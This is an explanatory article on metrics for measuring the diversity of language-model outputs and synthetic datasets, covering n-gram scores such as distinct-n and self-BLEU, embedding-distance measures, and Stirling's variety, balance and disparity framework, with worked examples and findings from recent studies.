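# Metrics for measuring the output diversity of language models and synthetic datasets

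## What a diversity score measures

A diversity metric takes a set of texts and returns a number for how much they differ. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) apply such metrics to language models' answers and to the datasets for training and testing those models. The texts that a metric scores together are its output set, which can be several answers to one prompt, answers to many prompts, or a whole dataset.

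People measure diversity mostly for practical reasons. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which more diverse training text improved performance on a range of tasks and could make up for a smaller dataset. A developer who samples many attempts at one problem, hoping that one succeeds, gains from the extra attempts only if they differ. Variation is a fault in other tasks, such as naming the capital of France, where any departure from the one right answer is an error (Dhingra, 2026, *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*).

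Diversity is difficult to measure because texts can differ in some respects and agree in others. For example, a model can answer one question twenty times in different words and say the same thing each time. Repeated answers vary because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. The sampling temperature controls the draw. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token. At 1, it uses the probabilities unchanged, and higher values give unlikely tokens a better chance. Training also affects how much the answers vary. A base model has learned only to predict large amounts of text. Post-training turns it into an assistant or reasoner through fine-tuning on example answers, tuning towards preferred answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that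 pass some check.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model family Olmo 3 through the stages of post-training, drawing 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6. On a story-writing task, a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the version that reasons at length before it answers, while a score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who computed only the first score would conclude that post-training made the stories more diverse. On school mathematics problems, the 16 answers had an effective number of about 1.3, meaning they were only as diverse as 1.3 equally common, wholly different answers. Part of that convergence comes from the model getting more of the answers right.

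### The choices inside a metric

Suppose the question is whether a city should close a street to cars, and a model gives three answers:

- A: "The city should close the street to cars."
- B: "Banning vehicles from that road is the right move."
- C: "The city should not close the street to cars."

A and B express the same view but share only the word "the", while C adds one word to A and expresses the opposite view.

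Scoring the diversity of a set of texts requires choosing how to represent each text, how to compare two representations, and how to combine the comparisons into one number. A text can be represented by its words or by an embedding, which is a long list of numbers that a trained model assigns so that texts it treats as similar lie close together. Which texts count as similar depends on what the model has learned to group, and Su and colleagues note that some embeddings capture meaning and others style. A text can also be represented by a label, such as its final answer. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts how many different final answers a model gives to a question, so two solutions that reach the same answer by different routes count once.

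The table compares the three street answers in two ways. The first treats each answer as a set of words and computes the share of two answers' combined vocabulary that appears in only one of them. The second uses only the label "for" or "against" and gives a distance of 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ.

| Pair | Distance by words | Distance by view |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 14/15 (0.93) | 0 |
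| A and C | 1/8 (0.13) | 1 |
| B and C | 15/16 (0.94) | 1 |
| Mean of the pairs | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The two means are equal by coincidence. Removing C raises the word score to 0.93 and lowers the view score to 0, while removing B instead gives a word score of 0.13 and a view score of 1. Two metrics can therefore give a set the same score while differing almost completely in which texts they score as different.

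The last step, combining the comparisons into one number, also affects the result. Suppose the model gives answer A a second time. When answers are compared by view, the sum of the pairwise distances rises from 2 to 3, because the new copy also differs from C, while the mean falls from 0.67 to 0.5. The repetition therefore counts as a gain in diversity under the sum but a loss under the mean. Papers use the names of these measures inconsistently. Su and colleagues found the sum of pairwise distances under three different names, one of which, "Remote-Clique", refers to the sum in one paper and the mean in another.

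### Within a prompt, across prompts, over a dataset

A diversity score also depends on which texts are scored together. Suppose two models each answer ten prompts ten times. The first gives a different answer to each prompt but repeats that answer all ten times. The second ignores what the prompt is about and gives the same ten answers, vague enough to fit anything, to every prompt. Each model's hundred texts contain ten distinct answers that appear ten times each, so both models get the same score when their texts are pooled across prompts.

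Ecologists have a standard way to distinguish these cases. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) explains it with a forest sampled in plots. When each diversity is an effective number, the diversity of all plots pooled together equals the average diversity within a plot multiplied by the diversity between plots. With prompts in place of plots, the first model has a diversity of 1 within prompts and 10 between them, and the second has 10 within and 1 between, so both have a pooled diversity of 10.

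Work on language models usually reports the within-prompt figure, sometimes with a second one across prompts. Kirk and Mediratta, in conference slides on the effects of post-training, score both levels with three metrics each. The two levels can also differ in real models. *ORPO* (2024), which introduces the preference-tuning method of the same name, generated eight answers per prompt and averaged the similarity of their embeddings. In both model families tested, the models tuned with ORPO gave the most similar answers to the same prompt. But across prompts, the small model Phi-2 gave less similar answers after ORPO than after DPO, a rival tuning method. *ORPO* infers that the method makes answers more specific to the instruction.

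That inference needs both figures. The across-prompt score in *ORPO* compares one answer from each prompt, which is closer to the forester's pooled diversity than to the diversity between plots. If the model with ten stock answers picks one at random for each of the ten prompts, the sample will contain six or seven different answers on average. The model would look fairly diverse across prompts even though the prompts have no influence on its answers. Phi-2's answers to the same prompt are highly similar, which rules out this explanation for its score.

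Diversity can also be measured within a single response, which may set out several perspectives. Dhingra reports a study in which post-training made separate responses more alike while each response came to cover more viewpoints. Other researchers compare simulated personas. The six studies of post-training that Dhingra sorts by level all describe their subject as diversity, but four look at answers to the same prompt, two look across prompts, one looks inside single responses and one compares personas, with some studies doing two of these.

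### Variety, balance and disparity

Even with the texts and the level fixed, "more diverse" can mean different things. The usual way to separate these meanings comes from *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007), which looks at how fields from ecology to energy policy use the word. Stirling treats diversity as a property of a system whose elements fall into categories, so strictly a single answer can't be diverse. He distinguishes variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly the elements spread over them), and disparity (how different the categories are from one another).

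Suppose twelve answers to the street question are sorted by their main argument. A set with four arguments has more variety than a set with two. If there are two arguments, a split of six and six has more balance than a split of eleven and one. A set divided between clean air and lost trade has more disparity than one divided between clean air and quiet, because clean air and quiet are both complaints about traffic.

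The properties are less independent than this suggests, because someone has to decide what counts as one category before counting them, and that decision is already a judgement about disparity. In Stirling's example of electricity, "renewable energy" is one category beside coal and nuclear power, or half a dozen if wind, solar, tidal and the rest count separately. Similarly, splitting "safety" as an argument for closing a street into the safety of children, of cyclists and of the elderly increases the variety of the set without any change to the texts.

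Nor is there a neutral way to combine the three. Stirling compares an energy supply that draws 90% of its power from one of three very different sources with a supply that draws equally on three more similar ones. He thinks one might reasonably call the first less diverse, but the ranking depends on how much weight balance gets against disparity. His own proposal is the sum

$$D = \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j,$$

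where $p_i$ is the share of category $i$ and $d_{ij}$ the distance between categories $i$ and $j$. For two arguments at distance 1, an even split of twelve answers gives 0.25, and a split of eleven and one gives 0.08. Exponents on the distances and on the shares let the user change the weights, and Stirling offers the formula as a tool for comparing such judgements, with no claim that one setting is correct.

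Van Dam objects to any measure that compares categories only in pairs. He imagines three industries that each employ three occupations. In the first case, all three industries share one occupation, which makes seven occupations overall. In the second, each pair of industries shares a different occupation, which makes six. Any two industries overlap to the same degree in both cases, so Stirling's sum is 4/15 for both. Van Dam's alternative, which is calculated from features over the whole set, gives 2.08 for the first case and 1.89 for the second. A pairwise metric would miss the same difference between sets of three essays that each make three arguments, and most distance-based metrics for text are pairwise.

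### What NLP papers count

*A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) uses Stirling's scheme to sort the measures in use. It covers 308 papers from the ACL Anthology, a large archive of NLP research, published between January 2019 and July 2024 with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title. Of these, 188 quantified diversity, using about 80 measures under more than 100 names. Over 40 of the measures fit the scheme, and the survey groups them into seven families.

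| Family | Property | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of categories | Variety | 78 |
| Evenness alone | Balance | 3 |
| Entropy and related indices | Variety and balance | 21 |
| Other mixtures | Variety and balance | 3 |
| Average pairwise distance | Disparity | 52 |
| Volume that the vectors span | Disparity | 3 |
| Other ways to combine distances | Disparity | 7 |

Almost no papers measure balance by itself, and no measure in the survey combines disparity with the other two properties. Among the papers on disparity, 84% use only plain averaging.

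Which properties a measure reflects depends on how the categories are defined. Papers that average the distances between texts mostly treat each text as its own category. Variety is then the number of texts, balance no longer varies, and the average measures only disparity. If the three street answers are instead grouped by view, with two for and one against, Stirling's $D$ is 2/9. The mean distance by view in the earlier table is 2/3, three times as much, and for any set the ratio between the two depends only on the number of texts. So when texts are grouped by view, the same average combines variety, balance and disparity. Estève and colleagues assigned measures to properties based on the measures' formulas, while Su and colleagues built a benchmark to test which properties the scores respond to in practice.

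Another 42 measures do not fit the scheme. The largest group, which appears in 43 papers, divides the number of different words or phrases by the total number. This ratio can fall when variety rises. For example, answer A alone has 7 different words out of 8, or 0.88, while answers A and C together have 8 out of 17, or 0.47. Human ratings of diversity also do not fit, because nobody knows whether the raters think in categories.

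Another group of measures compares the outputs with a reference set of texts. In some studies the reference is a collection curated for its diversity, and the outputs should resemble it. In others it is the training data or other earlier text, and the outputs should differ from it. This second comparison measures novelty. Estève and colleagues ask whether measures that need a reference should count as diversity measures.

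Novelty and diversity are worth distinguishing because either can occur without the other. If a newspaper's letters page has already printed answers A, B and C word for word, they have no novelty relative to that page, but they differ from one another as much as before. If a model proposes an unheard-of scheme for the street twenty times in the same words, the scheme is novel but the set of outputs has no diversity.

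## Word-level and phrase-level measures

The simplest diversity scores count repeated words and phrases. Most use n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The sentence "The city should close the street to cars" contains eight 1-grams (its single words) and seven 2-grams, from "the city" to "to cars".

### Distinct-n

*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) introduced the most common of these scores as part of work to make chatbots less dull. On film dialogue, a standard model of the time gave one of four stock replies, such as "I don't know" and "Oh my god", in 32% of cases.

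Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in an output set divided by the total number of n-grams. It equals 1 if no n-gram repeats and approaches 0 as repetition increases. The table applies it to the street answers from the previous section. Answers A and B are both in favor of closing the street to cars, and C is A with "not" added.

| Pair | Same view | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
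| A and B | Yes | 15/17 (0.88) | 15/15 (1.00) |
| A and C | No | 8/17 (0.47) | 9/15 (0.60) |

As in the comparison by words, the pair that agrees scores as more diverse than the pair that disagrees. Li and colleagues calculate distinct-2 by dividing by the number of words instead of the number of 2-grams, which would give 0.88 and 0.53. Later papers use both versions, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

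Li and colleagues found that adding a technique that favours non-redundant outputs made replies more varied in wording but not in meaning, as with "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue". A high score also did not mean that replies suited the conversation. On Twitter data, an older system that treated replying as a kind of translation had a distinct-1 of 0.098, against 0.051 for Li and colleagues' best model, but human raters told to favour replies specific to the message preferred Li and colleagues' model.

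### Correcting for length

Distinct-n falls as texts grow longer. Each extra word adds one to the total word count, but it adds to the number of different words only if it has not appeared before. Common words soon repeat, as "the" does at the fifth word of answer A.

Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, tested how sentence length affects Distinct-1, using sets of 2,000 sentences at a range of lengths. Some sets came from film subtitles and others from an artificial distribution of words that stayed the same at every length. Distinct-1 dropped sharply as length increased in both, and in the artificial sets the drop came from length alone.

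Their correction, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), divides the number of different words by the number one would expect in that much text. Suppose a vocabulary has $V$ words and someone draws $C$ words from it at random, with every word equally likely. One draw misses a given word with probability $(V-1)/V$, so all $C$ draws miss it with probability $((V-1)/V)^C$. The word therefore turns up at least once with probability 1 minus that figure. Adding this up over all $V$ words gives the expected number of different words, and

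$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]},$$

where $N$ is the number of different words that actually occur.

Some words are far more common than others, but Liu and colleagues assume that all words are equally likely because they had no efficient way to calculate the probability that a word never appears in a real text. They hypothesise that the expected number of distinct words in real text grows roughly in proportion to the number expected from uniform draws.

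The correction is tiny for small sets. With the 30,522-token vocabulary that Liu and colleagues use, the expected count for 17 words is 16.996, so the EAD of both street pairs equals their distinct-1 to two decimal places. For a text of 30,522 words, the expected count is about 19,300, and EAD is 58% higher than distinct-1. A handful of short answers will repeat common words long before it uses up the vocabulary, and EAD corrects little of that repetition.

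Liu and colleagues compared the scores with human judgement, using replies from ten dialogue methods on two datasets, one of everyday conversations and one of film subtitles. Each method had 100 groups of 15 replies, and at least three crowdworkers rated the diversity of each group. The table gives the correlation between each score and the ratings. Pearson's coefficient measures the strength of a straight-line relation, while the other two compare rankings.

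| Correlation with ratings | Conversations: distinct-1 | Conversations: EAD | Subtitles: distinct-1 | Subtitles: EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Spearman | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Kendall | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

EAD does better in every row, but the evidence is limited. Each correlation is based on only ten methods, so a few changes of rank can shift it substantially. The replies averaged only 8 to 11 words, a narrow range for testing a length correction, and the comparison covers only single words. Large disagreements with the raters also remain. On the conversation data, the raters ranked one method third of ten, but its EAD score ranked eighth.

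EAD does not always remove the dependence on length. On Twitter data, it still fell as texts got longer, which Liu and colleagues attribute to users fitting more into short messages. They recommend plotting EAD against length on the training data before relying on the metric.

### Vocabulary and entropy

Linguists had used distinct-1 for decades under the name type-token ratio, the number of different words (types) divided by the total number of words (tokens). They usually apply it to a single text, and they have developed versions that depend less on text length.

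The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) slides a window, typically 100 tokens wide, along the text and averages the ratio over all positions, so every ratio comes from the same amount of text. But one version in *Automatic Identification of Alzheimer's Disease using Lexical Features extracted from Language Samples* (2023) makes the window a tenth of the text's length, so the score depends on text length again.

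The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) works the other way round, fixing the ratio and measuring the length. *Reviews Matter* (2018), which applied it to 28 million chapters of fan fiction, sets out the procedure:

1. Read the text word by word, updating the type-token ratio.
2. When the ratio falls to 0.72, count one "factor" and start again from the next word.
3. Count the words left at the end as a fraction of a factor, depending on how far their ratio has fallen from 1 towards 0.72.
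4. Divide the number of words by the number of factors.

Many implementations also run the procedure backwards and average the two results. A higher MTLD means the writer goes longer before repeating words. Short texts give unreliable values. Answer A ends with a ratio of 0.875, which counts as 0.45 of a factor and gives an MTLD of about 18 words. Answer B repeats no words, so it has zero factors and no finite MTLD. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated patients with depression, leaves out conversations with fewer than 100 patient tokens because of this unreliability.

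Both measures describe the vocabulary of a single text, so averaging them over an output set does not measure how much the texts differ. For example, ten copies of a richly worded essay have the same average MTLD as one copy.

N-gram entropy depends on both how many different n-grams there are and how evenly they occur. If $p_i$ is the share of all n-grams that are n-gram $i$, the entropy in bits is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. For single words, it is 3.81 bits for A and B and 2.91 for A and C, the same ranking as distinct-1 gives. Length also affects entropy, as *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) notes. Entropy tends to rise with length because longer text has room for more different n-grams, while distinct-n falls.

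### Self-BLEU

Distinct-n pools all the texts, so it can't tell whether a phrase recurs within one text or across several. Self-BLEU compares each text with the others. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, a platform for testing text generators, built it from BLEU, a score that researchers in machine translation use to check a candidate translation against human reference translations. The calculation goes as follows:

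1. Take one text as the candidate and all the other texts in the set as references.
2. For each n up to a chosen maximum, often 4 or 5, find the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the references. A repeated n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in any one reference.
3. Take the geometric mean of these shares, and lower it if the candidate is shorter than the reference closest to it in length.
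4. Do the same for every text and average the results.

A higher self-BLEU means less diversity. With n up to 2, all eight words and six of the seven 2-grams in answer A also occur in C. The geometric mean of 1 and 6/7 is 0.93, and the penalty for A being one word shorter than C lowers it to 0.82. Scoring C against A also gives 0.82, so the pair's self-BLEU is 0.82. A and B share no 2-gram, so their self-BLEU is 0. Some papers, such as *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), plot 1 minus self-BLEU so that higher values mean more diversity.

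The maximum n greatly affects the scores. On image captions, Zhu and colleagues' six models scored between 0.92 and 0.97 with n up to 2, and between 0.41 and 0.78 with n up to 5. This change moved one model, TextGAN, from fourth most repetitive to second.

Self-BLEU also tends to rise with the number of texts in the set, even if the model stays the same, because each added text is another reference that the others can match. Set sizes vary widely across papers. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) scores sets of 5 texts, and *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) scores 10,000 at once. *Joint Generator-Ranker Learning for Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses a variant that computes BLEU for each pair separately and averages over pairs. This removes the effect of set size, but the result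 is not comparable with ordinary self-BLEU.

Comparing every text with every other is also slow. Five texts need 20 comparisons, and 10,000 need about 100 million. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reduced the number of comparisons by scoring only 1,000 of its 5,000 texts, each against the other 4,999.

Two programs may give different scores even with the same n and the same number of texts. The diffusion study found no standard implementation and large differences between those in use. It also suggests that Zhu and colleagues' code may include each text among its own references, which would create a perfect match and raise the score. *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) also reports a fault in how the official code chooses references, and therefore uses a different metric.

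### Compression, self-repetition and grammar

The compression ratio of a dataset is the size of its texts, joined into one file, divided by the size of that file after compression. A higher ratio means less diversity, because a compressor such as gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence. The ratio is quick to compute. However, gzip only detects repeats within 32 kilobytes of each other, or several thousand words, so it misses those farther apart, and the order of the texts can affect the result.

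Self-repetition scores count long n-grams that recur in different texts. This measures how often a model reuses longer passages, without counting the short, common phrases that any two English texts share.

Any of these counts can also be computed after a program replaces each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. "The council must ban the lorries from town" shares only the word "the" with answer A, but both sentences have the same sequence of eight parts of speech. Scores over part-of-speech sequences can therefore detect a sentence pattern that a model reuses with different words.

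### Which scores are redundant

Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues (2025) asked which of these scores add information in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*. Their main data are English summaries that six language models wrote of news articles, along with the articles themselves and human-written reference summaries. They also scored essays that people wrote with or without a model's help and five datasets of instructions for training models.

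Shaib and colleagues found that the compression ratio correlated moderately to highly with the other n-gram scores, so it can replace slower ones. They estimated that self-BLEU and the other pairwise scores would take 48 to 800 hours to compute for about 50,000 instructions. Self-repetition correlated only moderately with the compression ratios, and self-BLEU only weakly with the other scores, so they recommend reporting compression ratios, self-repetition of long n-grams, and self-BLEU.

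The abstract of a preprint version also lists BERTScore, which compares texts using the embeddings of their words, but the published abstract omits it. In the preprint, BERTScore showed no difference between human and model writing.

A low correlation shows that two scores differ, but not that both measure diversity. Self-BLEU hardly varied on the news summaries. On one of the two collections, it ranged only from 0 to 0.002 once all summaries had the same length, and a score that varies so little will correlate weakly with almost anything. Shaib and colleagues did not collect human judgements of diversity, so their results can help researchers avoid reporting redundant scores but do not show which score best matches the diversity readers notice.

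Text length can also distort comparisons. In Shaib and colleagues' data, the full news articles averaged 310 words and had a compression ratio of 2.51, while GPT-4's summaries averaged 62 words and had a ratio of 2.39, which makes the summaries appear more diverse. When they cut each text to the length of the shortest one for the same article, the order reversed, with a ratio of 2.16 for the articles and 2.21 for the summaries. They conclude that scores for texts of different lengths are not meaningfully comparable and that papers should always report length. However, cutting texts hides any repetition near the end of the longer ones.

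### When training changes length

Length is a particular problem in studies of post-training, which often changes how much a model writes. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) points out that instruction tuning and tuning towards human preferences lengthen outputs, so a tuned model may get lower n-gram scores just because it writes more. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) found that reinforcement learning may instead shorten stories, and added a penalty to the reward for stories shorter than the starting model's average. The study controls length during training because it also uses language models as judges, and there is no reliable way to correct a judge's score for length afterwards. It acknowledges that variation in length can itself be a kind of diversity.

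The bias towards shorter text does more damage when a developer selects training data by a diversity score or puts an n-gram count into the reward, because shortening text is an easy way to raise the score. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) reimplemented DivPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers and favours the more diverse one. It measures diversity by another kind of entropy, computed from the model's own word probabilities instead of n-gram counts. Among 3,000 pairs of five-sentence stories, the favoured story was on average 50 words shorter. Their own method accepts a pair only if the lengths differ by at most five words, which reduced the average gap to about one word.

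They also looked for a substitute for this entropy that takes less compute. Of the alternatives they tried, the type-token ratio correlated most strongly with it, but at only 0.20, so one of these common measures of lexical diversity is a poor predictor of the other.

### What the counts detect well

Wording scores are highly sensitive to sampling randomness. In their Olmo 3 study, Karouzos and colleagues compared the base model's recommended sampling settings with the lower temperature used in their main experiments. At the lower temperature, EAD fell by 18%, an embedding score by 11%, and a score for contradictions between answers by only 3%. Raising the temperature can therefore increase a wording score substantially while adding few real disagreements.

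Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, found a stronger version of this effect. They tested several rules for switching between a base model and its post-trained version while generating text. Switching at random produced 26% of the best available combinations of quality and diversity when they measured diversity by distinct-n, EAD and self-BLEU, but none when they used semantic entropy, a score that groups answers by meaning.

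A low wording score is more informative than a high one. Random text can score high, but a set of texts rarely scores very low without real repetition. Distinct-n immediately shows faults like the 32% of stock replies that Li and colleagues found, and their best method on that data raised distinct-1 from 0.006 to 0.018. Flagging answers A and C, which differ by one word, is also correct when the goal is to remove near-duplicates from a dataset, but judging whether that word matters requires a different measure.

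Counts can also show where repetition occurs. Before building their training data, Deshpande and colleagues sampled 20,000 stories from two models and looked for pairs of parts of speech that recurred across prompts. Although each prompt required a different set of three words, the repeated pairs clustered at the start of the stories. The researchers then told the models to redraft each story and avoid the repetition, and the second drafts were more diverse on average.

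## Distances between text embeddings

When compared by word counts, the phrases "close the street to cars" and "ban vehicles from that road" appear almost unrelated. An embedding model can place them close together because it is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Embedding-based measures score a set of texts by how spread out their vectors are.

### From texts to one number

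The calculation has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each text into a vector with a fixed number of entries. MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model, produces 384 numbers for a text of any length.
2. The cosine of the angle between two vectors gives their similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Cosine distance is 1 minus this similarity, so it runs from 0 to 2.
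3. A formula combines the distances into a score.

Most embedding models cut off a text at some maximum length, so the diversity score for long essays may only reflect their openings. The software tool in *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) computes 22 diversity measures and can split long texts into chunks and average the chunks' vectors.

For the third step, the most common choice is mean pairwise distance. With $n$ texts and a distance $d_{ij}$ between texts $i$ and $j$, it is

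$$\text{MPD} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}.$$

Other measures use the same vectors differently:

- Chamfer distance takes the distance from each text to its nearest neighbour and averages these.
- Cluster inertia first sorts the vectors into a chosen number of clusters, then adds up the squared distance from each vector to the centre of its cluster.
- Minimum-spanning-tree dispersion links all the texts into one network using the shortest possible total length of links, and reports that length.
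- Graph entropy divides each text's distances to the others by their total, so that they become shares that add up to 1. It computes the entropy of those shares and sums the result over all texts. The score is highest when every text is equally far from all the others.

These measures can disagree about very simple sets. For example, two sets might each contain twelve texts whose vectors have equal length and point in directions on a clock face. In the first set, six vectors point to 12 and six point to 6. In the second, one vector points to each hour.

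| Measure (with cosine distance, except for inertia) | Two piles of six | One at each hour |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Chamfer distance | 0 | 0.13 |
| Cluster inertia, two clusters | 0 | 7.0 |
| Spanning-tree dispersion | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Graph entropy | 21.5 | 26.1 |

The first set consists of two texts repeated six times each and the second has twelve different texts, but their mean pairwise distance is the same. The reason is that for vectors of length 1, the formula simplifies to

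$$\text{MPD} = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(1-\lVert\bar{e}\rVert^2\right),$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average of all the vectors. Only the length of that average matters, and in both sets the hands cancel out and the average is zero.

Spanning-tree dispersion even ranks the two piles above the full dial. Cosine distance is very small for small angles, so eleven one-hour steps add up to less than one step across the dial. With straight-line distances between the tips of the hands, the totals would be 2.0 for the piles and 5.7 for the full dial, so the choice of distance in the second step can reverse a ranking.

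### Which set should score higher

Mean pairwise distance can also be higher for a clumped set than for an evenly spread one. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) shows this with 16 points in a unit square. Placing four points at each corner gives a mean distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while spreading the points over the whole square gives 0.71. Someone who selects texts to maximise this measure will therefore choose texts at the extremes and omit those in the middle.

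Nearest-neighbour measures have the opposite weakness. If the 16 points form eight pairs of duplicates, every point has a neighbour at distance 0, so the Chamfer distance is 0 however far apart the pairs are. The Chamfer distance is higher when 15 points are in one corner and a single point is elsewhere.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three requirements for a measure that compares sets of the same size. The score should rise whenever some distances grow and the rest stay the same. Replacing a duplicate with any new item should also raise the score. Finally, small changes in the distances should never make the score jump. None of the existing measures they review meets all three. Mean pairwise distance fails the second, since moving one of the four points that share a corner to the centre of the square lowers the average. They construct two measures that do meet all three, but both take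 too long to compute to be practical. More recently, *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) proves that its own measure satisfies all three for points in Euclidean space, where distance is measured along a straight line.

These requirements reflect Mironov and Prokhorenkova's view of diversity as coverage of the space of possible outputs. In *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations*, Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues (2023) also object that average similarity can fail to distinguish a clustered set from an evenly spread one. But they also require that adding an exact duplicate leave the score unchanged. Under that rule, eleven copies of one answer and one copy of another are as diverse as six copies of each. The rule therefore excludes balance, one of Stirling's three properties, at least among identical texts. Measuring whether a model gives both answers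 equally often requires a measure that breaks the rule.

### The EmbDivBench test

Su and colleagues tested 21 measures with EmbDivBench, their benchmark for variety, balance and disparity. The measures fall into four families. Eight, including mean pairwise distance and Chamfer distance, combine distances directly. Six, such as cluster inertia, describe the geometry of the cloud of points. Five, such as the Vendi score, describe how the points are distributed. The last two, spanning-tree dispersion and graph entropy, treat the texts as a network.

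Each test is a series of five datasets of 10,000 items. Only one property changes along the series:

| Property | What changes over the five levels | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | 10, 20, 30, 40, then 50 categories | 10 groups of categories, equal category sizes |
| Balance | From one category with half the items to equal sizes | 50 categories in 10 groups |
| Disparity | The categories belong to 10, 20, 30, 40, then 50 groups | 50 categories of equal size |

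Disparity rises with the number of groups because categories in the same group are closely related. With 50 groups, each category stands alone.

The benchmark has a simulated part and a text part. In the simulated part, a program draws random vectors around category centres, which lie around group centres, so Su and colleagues know the true structure exactly. In the text part, the items are sentences from English Wikipedia, the categories are topics such as anthropology, and the groups are broader domains such as the humanities. The measures use only the vectors, without labels. Su and colleagues built each series five times with different random choices.

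Each measure's score was the Spearman correlation between its ranking of the five datasets and their true order. The score is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse, and 0.9 if the only error is a swap of two neighbouring datasets.

On the simulated vectors, six measures averaged at least 0.9 on all three properties, with little variation between runs. Mean pairwise distance was one of them, although it made some errors on variety and balance. On the Wikipedia sentences, no measure met that standard. The correlation for mean pairwise distance, averaged over the three properties, was about half its value on the simulated vectors. One measure based on the volume spanned by the vectors fell from 1.00 to 0.24 on disparity, which was the hardest property in both parts of the study.

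Graph entropy did best overall, with an average correlation of 0.88 on the text. Cluster inertia reached 0.85, Chamfer distance 0.82 and the Vendi score 0.77. Since these four come from different families, Su and colleagues conclude that no family is inherently inferior.

Su and colleagues found no measure in either part that isolated a single property, with a correlation of at least 0.9 on that property and between −0.2 and 0.2 on the other two. A rise in any of these scores is therefore not enough to tell whether a dataset gained topics, spread more evenly over them, or moved to topics that are further apart.

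Mean pairwise distance may be a weak measure of variety partly because it approaches a ceiling as the number of topics grows. Suppose texts on the same topic are at distance 0 and texts on different topics are at distance 1. With $k$ equally common topics in a large dataset, the mean is about $1 - 1/k$, which gives 0.90 for 10 topics, 0.975 for 40 and 0.98 for 50. Ordinary variation in how far apart the topics lie can easily hide the 0.005 difference between 40 and 50 topics.

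### How far the results carry

Su and colleagues tested only single sentences of 100 to 300 characters, so the ranking may not hold for essays or long chains of reasoning. Every dataset also had 10,000 items, which is very different from comparing sixteen answers to one prompt.

Topic is an imperfect proxy for meaning. One of the researchers checked 750 sentences and found that 17.9% did not fit their topic. For example, one sentence filed under prisons describes where the inventor of a hand-held metal detector studied electronics. Domain is also an imperfect proxy for distance, since "History of mathematics" and "Mathematician" belong to different domains. Su and colleagues found similar error rates at all five levels, so the errors probably make the test harder without favouring one end of a series. The test can't show whether a measure detects two opposing claims about the same topic.

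The main results use one embedding model, MiniLM. When Su and colleagues repeated the text part with two larger models, Qwen3 and E5, the order of the families stayed the same but the scores of individual measures changed. Mean pairwise distance, which had done poorly on variety and balance with MiniLM, did fairly well on both with Qwen3. With E5 it did well on balance but still poorly on variety. Graph entropy's score on disparity fell from 0.80 with MiniLM to 0.50 with Qwen3. Averaged over the three models, spanning-tree dispersion scored 0.70 on disparity and graph entropy scored 0.61, and Su and colleagues recommend spanning-tree dispersion for that property.

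The benchmark also checks only the order of the datasets, not the size of the differences, which matters for graph entropy in particular. Graph entropy uses each distance only as a share of a total, so halving every distance leaves the score unchanged. If training made all of a model's answers more alike in equal proportion, graph entropy would not change. Its scores also differ very little between datasets. For 1,000 texts the maximum is about 6,907. In the *emb-diversity* paper, 1,000 lines of news scored 6,898.4 and a mixture of news, scientific abstracts, code-hosting archives and video transcripts scored 6,902.2, while mean pairwise distance rose from 0.812 to 0.952.

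### Why people keep mean pairwise distance

Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all. They suggest Chamfer distance or spanning-tree dispersion for measuring variety, and graph entropy for measuring balance or when no single property matters most.

*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) uses mean pairwise distance as the primary measure because its expected value does not depend on the number of texts. Any two texts from a random sample are a random pair, so the average over all pairs estimates the same quantity whether the sample has 20 texts or 2,000. A smaller sample only makes the estimate noisier. Graph entropy and spanning-tree dispersion are sums, so they grow as a set gets larger. Chamfer distance is an average, but it tends to fall as the set grows because each added text may become another text's nearest neighbour.

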